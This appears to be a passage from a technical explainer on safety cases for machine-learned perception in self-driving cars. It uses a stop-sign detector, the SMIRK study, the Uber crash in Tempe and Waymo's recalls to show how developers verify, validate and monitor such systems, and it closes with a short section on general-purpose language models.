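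The comparison of cars A and B assumed perfect repairs. Suppose that one repair in ten creates a new failure mode with a rate of 0.000001 per hour, so that ten repairs add one such mode on average. After 100,000 hours, these new modes raise car A's expected failure rate from 0.00000005 to about 0.000001 per hour, roughly twenty times higher. Rerunning old tests will catch a returning fault, but not a new one that no old test covers. Developers therefore need some new driving data collected after the last repair before they quote a rate.

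## Building a safety argument from both kinds of evidence

Developers who have tested the detector, searched for new failures and estimated how many remain still have to show how these results add up to an acceptably safe car. Many do this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing a safety case as a tree:

| Element | Shape | Example for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim: "The detector finds stop signs in thick fog" |
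| Strategy | Parallelogram | A way of dividing the claim: "Argue over each level of fog" |
| Solution | Circle | The evidence at the bottom, such as a test report |
| Context | Rounded box | The operational design domain to which the claim applies |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | "Artificial fog affects the detector as real fog does" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing this strategy |

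A diamond under a goal marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. In a GSN diagram, a reviewer can see which evidence each claim relies on and where the developers have only assumed something, but drawing a bad argument in GSN doesn't make it a good one.

### One branch for each kind of failure

Suppose the car may have at most 0.0001 hazardous misses an hour, where a hazardous miss is a stop sign that the car finds too late to stop for, or never finds. The developers can divide this claim according to whether a failure mode was on their list on a stated date. Every failure then belongs to exactly one branch, so the two rates add up to the total:

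- **G1:** The car has at most 0.0001 hazardous misses an hour.
  - **G2:** Listed failure modes cause at most 0.00003 of these.
    - **G2.1:** Every listed mode has a requirement that covers it.
    - **G2.2:** The detector meets each requirement.
    - **G2.3:** The misses that the requirements still permit add up to no more than 0.00003 an hour.
  - **G3:** Unlisted failure modes cause at most 0.00007.
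    - **G3.1:** The team searched a stated space with a stated test for failure.
    - **G3.2:** Unlisted failures occur no more often than a stated rate.
    - **G3.3:** A safeguard stops a stated share of them from becoming hazardous.

Test reports and proofs support G2.2, and a road test supports G3.2. G2.3 is easy to forget, but a requirement that allows 5% of signs to be missed in fog still allows some hazardous misses, and someone has to work out how many.

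The branch for listed failures rests on these assumptions:

- The network in the car behaves like the one the testers examined.
- The labels correctly show where the signs are.
- Artificial test conditions affect the detector as real ones do.
- The car will meet each condition as often as the developers expect.

The branch for unlisted failures needs others:

- The test driving was a fair sample of real use.
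- Somebody would have noticed a miss.
- The team decided before the test what would count as one failure mode.
- Nobody has changed the system since the test.
- The safeguard doesn't fail in the same situations as the detector.

### What AMLAS supplies

AMLAS, the guidance that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, provides GSN patterns with blanks for the details of each project. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present the method again and apply it to the stop-sign detector. (Their version of SR2 plainly limits false detections to under 1% per frame.) AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces one part of the argument:

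1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Turn them into requirements that a machine-learning engineer can use.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the network on data that its developers have not used.
6. Install it in the car, test it there and plan how to monitor it.

The pattern for stage 5 starts from the claim that the network satisfies one requirement. It supports this with claims that the verification was independent of development, that the test results show the requirement is met, and that the test equipment represents the equipment in service. Another supporting claim is that the test data are sufficient to check the requirement's intent as well as its wording. If the developers also rely on a proof, they must argue that the mathematical model matches the real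 network and its surroundings.

All of this supports G2, as does stage 6, which checks that installation hasn't changed the network's behaviour. In the stop-sign example, the onboard computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The network in the car therefore differs slightly from the one that passed stage 5, so the developers rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware.

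AMLAS addresses unlisted failures less directly. Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather verification data with an "adversarial mindset", which may expose unlisted failures. Developers may then have to return to an earlier stage. Stage 6 also includes a claim that monitoring in service will deal with violated assumptions. But no AMLAS pattern contains a claim like G3.2 about how often unlisted failures occur. AMLAS mostly uses "validation" to mean checking that the requirements, data or deployment platform are adequate, which is closer to Boehm's sense.

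This limit is deliberate. Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable level of risk as an input from the wider safety process, and their first pattern assumes that this process has identified the right requirements. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS must be combined with guidance for the whole system, such as ISO 21448. A carmaker that used only AMLAS would have a well-developed G2, but G3 would have a diamond under it, marking it as undeveloped.

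Developers applied AMLAS to a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Once the system was in use, they found a hazard that their original analysis had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map, and a test that scored only the diagnosis would have counted that as a success.

### The SMIRK case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it is the first by people who did not help create the method. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO network judges whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then compares the image with the training data, using a second network that compresses and reconstructs it. This network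 reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so the car doesn't brake if the reconstruction error is too large. The operational design domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 pictures. The pedestrians in them were a businesswoman, a child and a road worker, none of whom appeared in the training data:

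| Requirement | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per picture of at most 0.1% within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-picture sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone gives too many false alarms, so the system depends on the safety cage. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the cage meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement is good results in 99% of sequences, which allows at most 1% to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences have too many misses, which is within the table's limit but fails the written requirement.

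The cage also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the extra misses were of the road worker, probably because he looks least like the people in the training pictures. All three human figures went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the pictures. On that basis, the system missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of his pictures within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. The system meets the limit only on average across the three figures, and road workers are more likely than most people to be standing on a country road.

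The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of values appears at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. Both runs count as passes because the test requires only that SMIRK brakes. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The car and the pedestrian were about a second apart, long enough for hard braking to slow the car by several metres per second, so a reviewer should ask what went wrong.

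Most of the evidence supports the branch for listed failures:

| Evidence | Branch it serves |
|---|---|
| Independent tests on pictures | Listed |
| 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with objects such as cubes and cones | Listed |
| The same scenarios with all numbers varied at random by up to 10% | Mostly listed, since the variations stay close to cases the team chose |
| Formal inspection of the requirements, which added two that were missing | Unlisted |
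| Safety cage | Unlisted, but only for needless braking |

SMIRK never braked for a cube or a cone, which is some evidence that the cage can reject objects that were not in the training data. But the team chose those objects, and it switched the cage off for anything closer than ten metres because the results at that range were unreliable.

The case has no evidence for G3.2. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in their simulator unless somebody scripts it. The missing evidence matters little for a system that will run only in that simulator, because its developers can list nearly everything in the simulator, but it would be the largest gap in a case for a real car.

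### A budget that fails although every requirement is met

A risk budget shows such a gap. Suppose 2% of the car's driving hours are foggy, with 0.001 hazardous misses an hour, and the other listed conditions make up 98%, with 0.00001 an hour. The unlisted part of the budget is the estimate of 0.0008 failures an hour from the modes seen once in 10,000 hours, assuming all those failures would be hazardous misses.

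| Source | Share of hours | Hazardous misses per hour in those hours | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Other listed conditions | 98% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Unlisted failure modes | 100% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Total | | | 0.00083 |

The listed conditions together contribute about 0.00003, so G2 holds and the detector meets every requirement, but the total is still more than eight times the limit. Further work on fog would barely help, because even if the detector never missed another sign in fog, the total would fall only to 0.00081.

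The developers can keep driving and repairing, or they can contain failures that they cannot name. If a safeguard stops 11 out of 12 unlisted failures, the total becomes

$$0.00003 + \frac{0.0008}{12} \approx 0.000097,$$

which is just inside the limit.

A fog sensor could not do this, because it reacts to only one cause, which is already on the list. The safeguard has to react to something that missed signs have in common whatever the cause, such as a junction ahead where the car has not established that it has right of way. The car could then slow down until a map or another sensor shows whether it does. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs, which Burton lists among the common safeguards, can make a system less safe. SMIRK's cage, for example, reduced needless braking by ignoring more pedestrians. A car that slows down whenever it is unsure has the opposite problem of braking too often, so it needs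 a separate limit on needless braking.

The figure of 11 out of 12 must also be measured on failures that the designers had not seen. If they tuned the safeguard on the misses in the log, its success on those misses is weak evidence that it would stop misses from unlisted modes. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 12 gets through, the safeguard would have to stop 35 unseen failures in a row, ideally from 35 different modes, but the 10,000-hour test found only 14 modes.

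Even if both estimates are reasonable, 0.000097 is an expected value, not an upper bound. The true rate could be higher or lower, so the claim that the car meets the limit of 0.0001 is not much more likely to be true than false. If the unlisted rate is really 0.0015, the top of its plausible range, the total is about 0.00016. The safeguard's success rate is also uncertain. If it stopped 11 of 12 failures in a test, the 95% lower bound on that rate is only 66%. At 66%, the total would be about 0.0003, even with the unlisted rate at its original 0.0008.

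The developers could avoid multiplying estimates by testing the complete car, with its safeguard, for 30,000 hours. If no hazardous miss occurred, the test would show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 per hour. But a car with a true rate of 0.000097 per hour has only about a 5% chance of passing. An 80% chance would require a true rate of about 0.000007 per hour, so the developers need a total well below the limit.

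### Repairing the car without using up the evidence

When the road test reveals a new failure mode, such as signs crossed by a hard-edged shadow, the developers write a requirement for it, retrain the detector and verify the new version against this requirement and the old ones. They then validate it on fresh data from drives not used in the repair. If those drives reveal another failure mode, the developers repeat the process.

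After the repair, the shadow recordings are no longer evidence about unlisted failures, so they no longer support G3.2. They can only show that the new version handles a listed failure. ISO calls for complete testing to be documented for every version intended for production, including the parts that the change did not affect, and the old recordings are still useful for that.

Reusing test recordings as if they were new can make an unsafe car look safe. Suppose the developers repair all 14 modes from the 10,000-hour test and replay the recordings without failure. If they treat the replay as a new test, the $3/t$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.0003 failures an hour. With the safeguard, the total would seem to be 0.000055, well within the budget. But the repairs addressed only modes that had already appeared. Unless the repairs also helped with unseen modes, those modes still cause about 0.0008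 failures an hour. A new 10,000-hour test would produce about eight failures, and the chance of having none is 0.03%.

Reuse can be harder to spot than this. A new drive along the roads where the developers collected their training pictures will pass many of the same signs. In SMIRK's system tests, four of the 25 scenarios used a businessman figure that also appears in the training data, although the team had carefully kept the figures in its picture tests separate from those in training. Those four scenarios are therefore weaker evidence than the other 21.

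The loop may never produce a convincing case. Burton expects that developers of many applications will have to restrict the situations in which the system operates, or accept that it will be available less often. Excluding fog would reduce only the listed part of the stop-sign budget. Limiting the car to roads with an up-to-date map of stop signs would do more, because the car could use the map to catch misses from any cause.

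### When a second argument lowers confidence

G1 needs both branches because each covers different failures, so strong evidence in one does not make up for doubts about the other. The branches can also share an assumption, so they may not be independent. If the verification tests and the road test both use labelling rules that ignore half-hidden signs, both branches will look stronger than they are.

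In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled an argument about a simplified safety system with two supporting "legs", one based on testing and the other on verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, adding a second leg reduced confidence, even though its results were entirely favourable. They took no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

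An invented example shows how this is possible. After verification, the developers are 90% sure that their labels reveal misses. If the labels do, the developers are 95% sure that the detector is safe, which here means that it misses 2% of signs and not 5%. If the labels hide misses, verification has told them nothing, and they give even odds. Overall, they are 90.5% confident. They then drive past 59 signs and record no miss:

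| Possibility | Belief before the drive | Chance of recording no miss | Belief after the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels work, detector safe | 85.5% | 30% | 71.5% |
| Labels work, detector unsafe | 4.5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Labels hide misses, detector safe | 5% | 100% | 13.9% |
| Labels hide misses, detector unsafe | 5% | 100% | 13.9% |

Their confidence that the detector is safe falls to about 85%. Even a safe detector would usually have missed at least one of the 59 signs, so the perfect record is a reason to suspect the labels. That suspicion also weakens the verification result. The remedy is to check the labels rather than drive more under the same rules. If a second team showed that the labels do reveal misses, confidence before the drive would be 95%, and the same clean record would raise it to 99%.

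Numbers can also hide a missing step in the logic. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, examined an argument about a pedestrian detector that sometimes drew its boxes too small. The developers' remedy was to make every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Two claims supported the goal that the larger boxes always cover the pedestrian in use:

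- The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.
- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

When the researchers translated this argument into formal logic, the goal did not follow, even though the argument looks sufficient. It also needed the claim that each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. With these additions, a theorem prover confirmed the argument.

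Some methods calculate confidence in a goal by combining the confidence in each supporting claim. Cheng and colleagues show that if both original claims were certain, such a method could assign 100% confidence to the goal even though the labels might still be wrong. They conclude that the combined figure is only an upper bound. The bound applies to the confidence this argument can justify, since the goal might be true for other reasons.

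For simplicity, their proof also relies on a very strong version of the first claim, that whatever holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the operational design domain. This assumes away every failure mode absent from the training data, and so everything G3 is about. Formal logic can show that an argument needs such a claim, but developers still need evidence from the road to support it.

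In Assurance 2.0, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, developers record such doubts in the safety case as "defeaters". A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, such as "the labels may omit half-hidden signs". The developers investigate it and change the argument if the doubt is justified. If it isn't, they keep the defeater in the case with the evidence against it, so that a later reviewer doesn't have to start again. They can also accept a doubt that they could not resolve, but they have to say so and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Recording defeaters can't reveal a doubt that nobody has had, but it makes the engineers' doubts more likely to reach the person who approves the release.

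### Deciding whether to release

ISO's 2019 specification bases that decision on four points:

1. The validation strategy covered all specified use cases and the known triggering events, and took account of differences from earlier projects.
2. The system can reach a state without unreasonable risk when necessary, even if people misuse it in foreseeable ways.
3. The developers completed enough verification and validation, met the acceptance criteria and saw no unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event.
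4. If they did see such behaviour, they have evidence that the risk is still not unreasonable.

The recommendation then follows from a simple rule:

| Points satisfied | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Acceptance |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Conditional acceptance |
| Any other result | Rejection |

A conditional acceptance sets a date by which the developers must show that the risk is not unreasonable. ISO's wording leaves some doubt about whether the car may go on sale before then, and a cautious reviewer would assume that it may not.

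Without its safeguard, the example car is clearly rejected because its estimated risk is over eight times the limit. With the safeguard, it could receive at most conditional acceptance if the road test recorded even one hazardous miss, and an estimate of 0.000097 would be weak evidence for point 4.

A literal reading of point 3 also favours short tests. A car that averages 0.000097 hazardous misses an hour has a 91% chance of completing 1,000 hours without one, but only a 5% chance of completing 30,000. The requirement for enough testing has to prevent developers from ending a test early, so they should fix its length before it starts.

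A reviewer of the stop-sign case could ask:

- On what date did the developers close their list of failure modes, and whose knowledge went into it?
- How many hazardous misses do the requirements still permit?
- Does any group of people, place or condition do much worse than the average?
- Which test data played no part in training, tuning or repairs?
- How would anyone have noticed a miss?
- Had the safeguard's designers seen the failures that the testers used to measure it?
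- Is the total risk an estimate or an upper bound?
- Which assumption would damage both branches if it were false?

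## Keeping the argument valid after release

A safety case applies to one version of a car, on roads like those where its developers collected their evidence. After release, the car drives much farther than it did in testing, and both the roads and the software change. The extra driving and each of these changes can expose a failure mode that the safety case doesn't list or make one of its assumptions false.

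### Why failures keep turning up

A failure mode that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in a one-million-mile road test. In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025), the American road-safety regulator. At that rate, the fleet would encounter the failure mode every five weeks on average. NHTSA had just learned that one robotaxi had driven past a stopped school bus, and it inferred, partly from the mileage, that there had probably been other cases.

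The surroundings can also change while the car stays the same. The risk budget for the stop-sign car assumed that 2% of its hours would be foggy. If the company expands to a city where 5% of hours are foggy, the same detector's listed failure modes will cause about 0.00006 hazardous misses an hour, twice their limit.

Developers can introduce new failure modes when they retrain a network or rewrite the software around it. Yet the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American research agenda, finds little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components once in operation.

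### What to count, and when to reopen the case

Clause 13 of the 2022 ISO standard, which covers the operation phase, requires carmakers to define a field-monitoring process before release and to use it afterwards. They look for hazards and triggering conditions that the original analysis missed, and for changes that undermine its assumptions, such as new traffic rules. When they find a problem, they assess the risk and decide on a response, such as restricting the function until a repair is ready.

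UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, ties monitoring more closely to the safety case. Its safety performance indicators are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and the developers have to reopen that part of the argument. This differs from an ordinary performance figure, such as average journey time, which can get worse without contradicting anything in the safety case. UL 4600 leaves the choice of indicators and thresholds to the developers. For the stop-sign car they might choose these:

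| Claim | What to count | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| Fog makes up 2% of driving | Foggy hours | The share exceeds 2% |
| The detector copes with fog | Hazardous misses in fog | There is more than one per 1,000 foggy hours |
| Unlisted failures are rare | Failures that match no entry on the list | There are more than eight per 10,000 hours |
| The safeguard contains unlisted failures | Missed signs at which the car slowed down anyway | The share falls below 11 in 12 |

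Chance variation makes these thresholds harder to apply. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours a week and is claimed to average at most 0.0001 hazardous misses an hour, or ten a week. A fleet exactly at that limit would have 16 or more misses in about 5% of weeks and four or fewer in about 3%. A weekly count of 16 or more is therefore good evidence that the claim is false, four or fewer is good evidence that it is true, and anything in between is inconclusive. Developers who reopen the case only at 16 treat inconclusive counts as if they supported the claim, so a cautious company would start investigating well below 16.

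Waiting for crashes would also be slow. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal new failure modes before anyone is hurt. Some near misses are hard to recognise. In Dietterich's example, a car must keep two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car records a gap of more than two metres, so it reports no problem. To count this as a near miss, software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put.

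Somebody then has to trace each alarm to the claims it affects, and keeping a safety case up to date is still mostly manual work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors directly to the goals in a GSN diagram. Some monitors would reopen a goal when the system violates an assumption, and others when a confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, software would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence for the last two groups. The researchers have built only the part that works before release, and demonstrated it on a hypothetical nuclear inspection robot.

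### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Monitoring a fleet shows what has already gone wrong. A car can also check each picture as it arrives and slow down if the picture is unlike anything in the training data. The software scores each picture for unfamiliarity. One method measures the distance to the most similar training picture, and another estimates how probable the picture is, given the training data. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so most methods compare a network's internal features instead.

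To set a threshold, the developers can score a large set of familiar pictures not used in training and pick the value that only 1% of the scores exceed. At 30 frames a second, even 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour. The developers can reduce these by raising the threshold or by having the car react only when several frames in a row exceed it, but the car will then miss more unfamiliar pictures.

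*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a comparison of many such methods, gives an idea of how steep this trade is. Its main measure is the chance that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a familiar one, where 50% would be guessing. With networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, one of the best methods reached about 96% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, but only 78% when they were similar. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, those figures translate roughly as follows:

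| Unfamiliar pictures | Ranked correctly | Caught with 5% false alarms | Caught with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different from training | 96% | 80% | 27% |
| Similar to training | 78% | 29% | 2% |

Dietterich calls the detection methods mature, which seems generous, but he also says that none is guaranteed to catch everything new. An experiment he describes helps explain why. A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was then tested on pictures from the other four. Training had moved the six known classes away from the centre of the network's feature space. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, but others landed among the known classes, where no score based on those features could separate them. A network learns only the features its training task requires, and these may not be the ones that distinguish a new object. Dietterich suggests learning the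 features from far more varied pictures.

Detecting unfamiliar pictures is also different from detecting wrong answers. SMIRK's safety cage rejected many pictures of the road worker although the detector had correctly found him. Conversely, a bus with a photograph of a stop sign on its side may mislead the network and still look familiar, because the network has seen thousands of buses and stop signs.

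### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each new label made it disregard her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to stop the car reacting to false alarms. The operator was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at her phone.

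The main failure mode was foreseeable but unlisted. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, yet the NTSB found that the system's design made no allowance for them. The other two weaknesses were known. Uber had chosen the braking delay and relied on the operator to compensate, and accident investigators had long been aware that people who supervise automation stop paying attention.

Uber removed the delay, changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and improved its supervision of operators. When engineers ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian early enough to brake. This result is good evidence that the repair addressed this collision, but weak evidence that it would prevent a different one. Uber agreed to sell the programme in December 2020, before the cars had driven enough to provide stronger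 evidence.

### The buses that Waymo's cars stopped for

American drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explained this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car.

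Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. The company installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. By then the cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour, and none had hit anyone.

Stopping for school buses was a known requirement, and the cars stopped correctly but then moved off too soon. Analysts doing an STPA consider whether each control action might end too soon, so this failure was also foreseeable, though connecting it with a change in the prediction software would have taken some imagination. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped, since the cars had recognised the buses.

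The correction was not enough. Austin ISD, the school district in Texas's capital, counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software. But *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the previous autumn's rate of nearly two a week, the fleet would have received over 30 in the school weeks since then. If the cars were still encountering buses as often, and cameras were still recording them, something Waymo changed after the recall seems to have worked much better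 than the recall itself.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

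Remote assistance is a safeguard against situations that engineers did not foresee, but here a remote assistant mistakenly overrode a correct stop. That error was foreseeable and belongs in the safety case. The 2022 ISO standard expressly covers remote assistance when it can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. Waymo could measure the error rate by showing its assistants recorded scenes with known answers and counting their mistakes.

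### Construction zones and floods

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of them drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the official explanation that the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a rule meant to avoid one problem overrode a more important rule. Analysts could miss such a conflict if they examined each rule on its own.

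Waymo stopped freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall record, the new software was introduced from 16 June and freeway driving resumed from 25 June. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The authorities cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

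Construction zones are common on freeways, so the situation was foreseeable from the start, and by November the failure mode was known. The repair had not eliminated it. It is harder to say whether the repair made failures less frequent, because nobody outside the company knows how many zones the cars handled correctly between June and November. A safety performance indicator for this claim would need that number as well as the number of failures.

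In April, a Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded road. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that 3,791 vehicles were recalled because their software could let a car slow down and then continue into standing water. The slowing suggests that the cars detected something but responded wrongly. Waymo first tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and NHTSA (2026) described a permanent remedy as still under development. Narrowing the operational design domain like this is often the quickest response to a new failure mode because it can be done without a correct diagnosis. Here, it relies on forecasts and maps to identify the flooded roads.

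### What an update invalidates

The August 2025 release shows why it isn't enough to retest the part that changed. Waymo changed the prediction software, and the failure appeared in a feature that it had left alone. To find the affected evidence, engineers have to follow the output of the changed part to everything that uses it:

| Change to the stop-sign car | Evidence to renew | Whether earlier mileage counts |
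|---|---|---|
| It no longer drives in thick fog | Tests that it recognises thick fog | Yes, without the hours in thick fog |
| Developers retrain the detector | Every requirement test and every proof, because all the weights may have changed, then tests of the whole car | Only with evidence that the new version behaves like the old one |
| A new camera | All of the above, plus the checks that the training pictures match the camera | Very little |
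| New prediction software | Tests of any driving behaviour that uses predictions, but not the detector's own tests | Only with evidence that the car behaves as before |

Replaying old recordings can provide evidence of similar behaviour. The new version can fail in two ways: where the old one also failed, or where the old one succeeded. If the old version's failure rate is $\lambda_{\text{old}}$, and $\delta$ is the rate of failures that only the new version makes, then

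$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \le \lambda_{\text{old}} + \delta.$$

Suppose the old version drove a million hours without a hazardous miss, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.000003 an hour. The engineers replay 100,000 of those hours through the new version and examine every moment at which the two versions behave differently. If none of the differences is a hazardous miss, $\delta$ is at most 0.00003, and the total is 0.000033, eleven times the old bound. If they replay all million hours with the same result, the total is 0.000006, only twice the old bound. (Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence in the sum is at least 90%.)

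Replaying recordings is a valid test of the new version only if it was not trained on them. Replay also becomes unreliable once the new version behaves differently from the old one, because the other drivers in the recording are still reacting to the old version. If the new version brakes a second later, the driver behind may react differently, and the recording doesn't include that reaction.

### Releasing in stages

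A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first. The school-bus fault gives a rough idea of how well this works. Twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November, at two million miles a week, come to about one per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since not every one leads to a citation. Suppose that the company notices the first event and needs eight weeks to install a correction everywhere, about as long as Waymo took:

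| Share of the fleet with the new software | Average wait for the first event | Expected events before the correction is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 14 |
| 5% | 12 weeks | Fewer than 2 |

Staging sharply reduces the number of events, but somebody still has to experience the first one. It also takes time. Waymo's release was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. If 5% of the cars had used it for four weeks, they would have driven 400,000 miles, with about a 72% chance of no citation. A short first stage can catch a fault that appears every day, but a clean result is only weak evidence against one as rare as this. Companies that update their software every few weeks can't wait 12 weeks each time.

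Developers can test a new version without exposing anyone to its risks by running it in the background while the old one drives. This would have revealed the problem with Waymo's August release if the new version had planned to move near a school bus while the old one waited. Developers can also put trained drivers in the first cars, though the accident in Tempe shows that these drivers need supervision too.

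The case for accepting some risk is that robotaxis may already be safer than the drivers they replace. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to Waymo's own data over 170 million miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Delaying a good update keeps cars with the old faults on the road, and holding back the service means people do more of the driving.

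But the people who benefit from a lower average accident rate are not always the ones at risk from faults discovered after release. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile was falling. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a child getting off a school bus has no say in which software version an approaching car is running. The company also decides when a repair is good enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it judged its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

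Austin ISD had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road only while school buses were running, from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and again in the afternoon. That would have removed most of the exposure to this failure mode and let Waymo keep collecting evidence about everything else. Such a restriction seems reasonable for a known failure mode with an unproven repair, and the company could have lifted it once replays and supervised drives near real buses had shown that the cars remained stopped.

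## Applying the distinction to general-purpose models

The stop-sign detector performs one task on known kinds of road, but a large language model has no such limits. It generates text, often controls other software, and may be asked to answer a medical question, write a program or book a flight. It is still a learned component with known and unknown failure modes, so it needs both verification and validation. But most of the methods described so far depend on a list of conditions, a specification or a way to mark answers, and the model's developers may have none of these.

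### What the developers lack

The detector's developers could list fog, glare and four other features because a road limits what a camera sees, but nobody can write a comparable list of everything people might ask a language model to do. Without a bounded operational design domain, developers also have no operational profile from which to draw a representative test.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five cover the system's surroundings, hazards and requirements, and are hard to carry out for a model whose eventual application is unknown. The next two, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are hard for any learned component. The last step, assembling the safety case, depends on the other seven.

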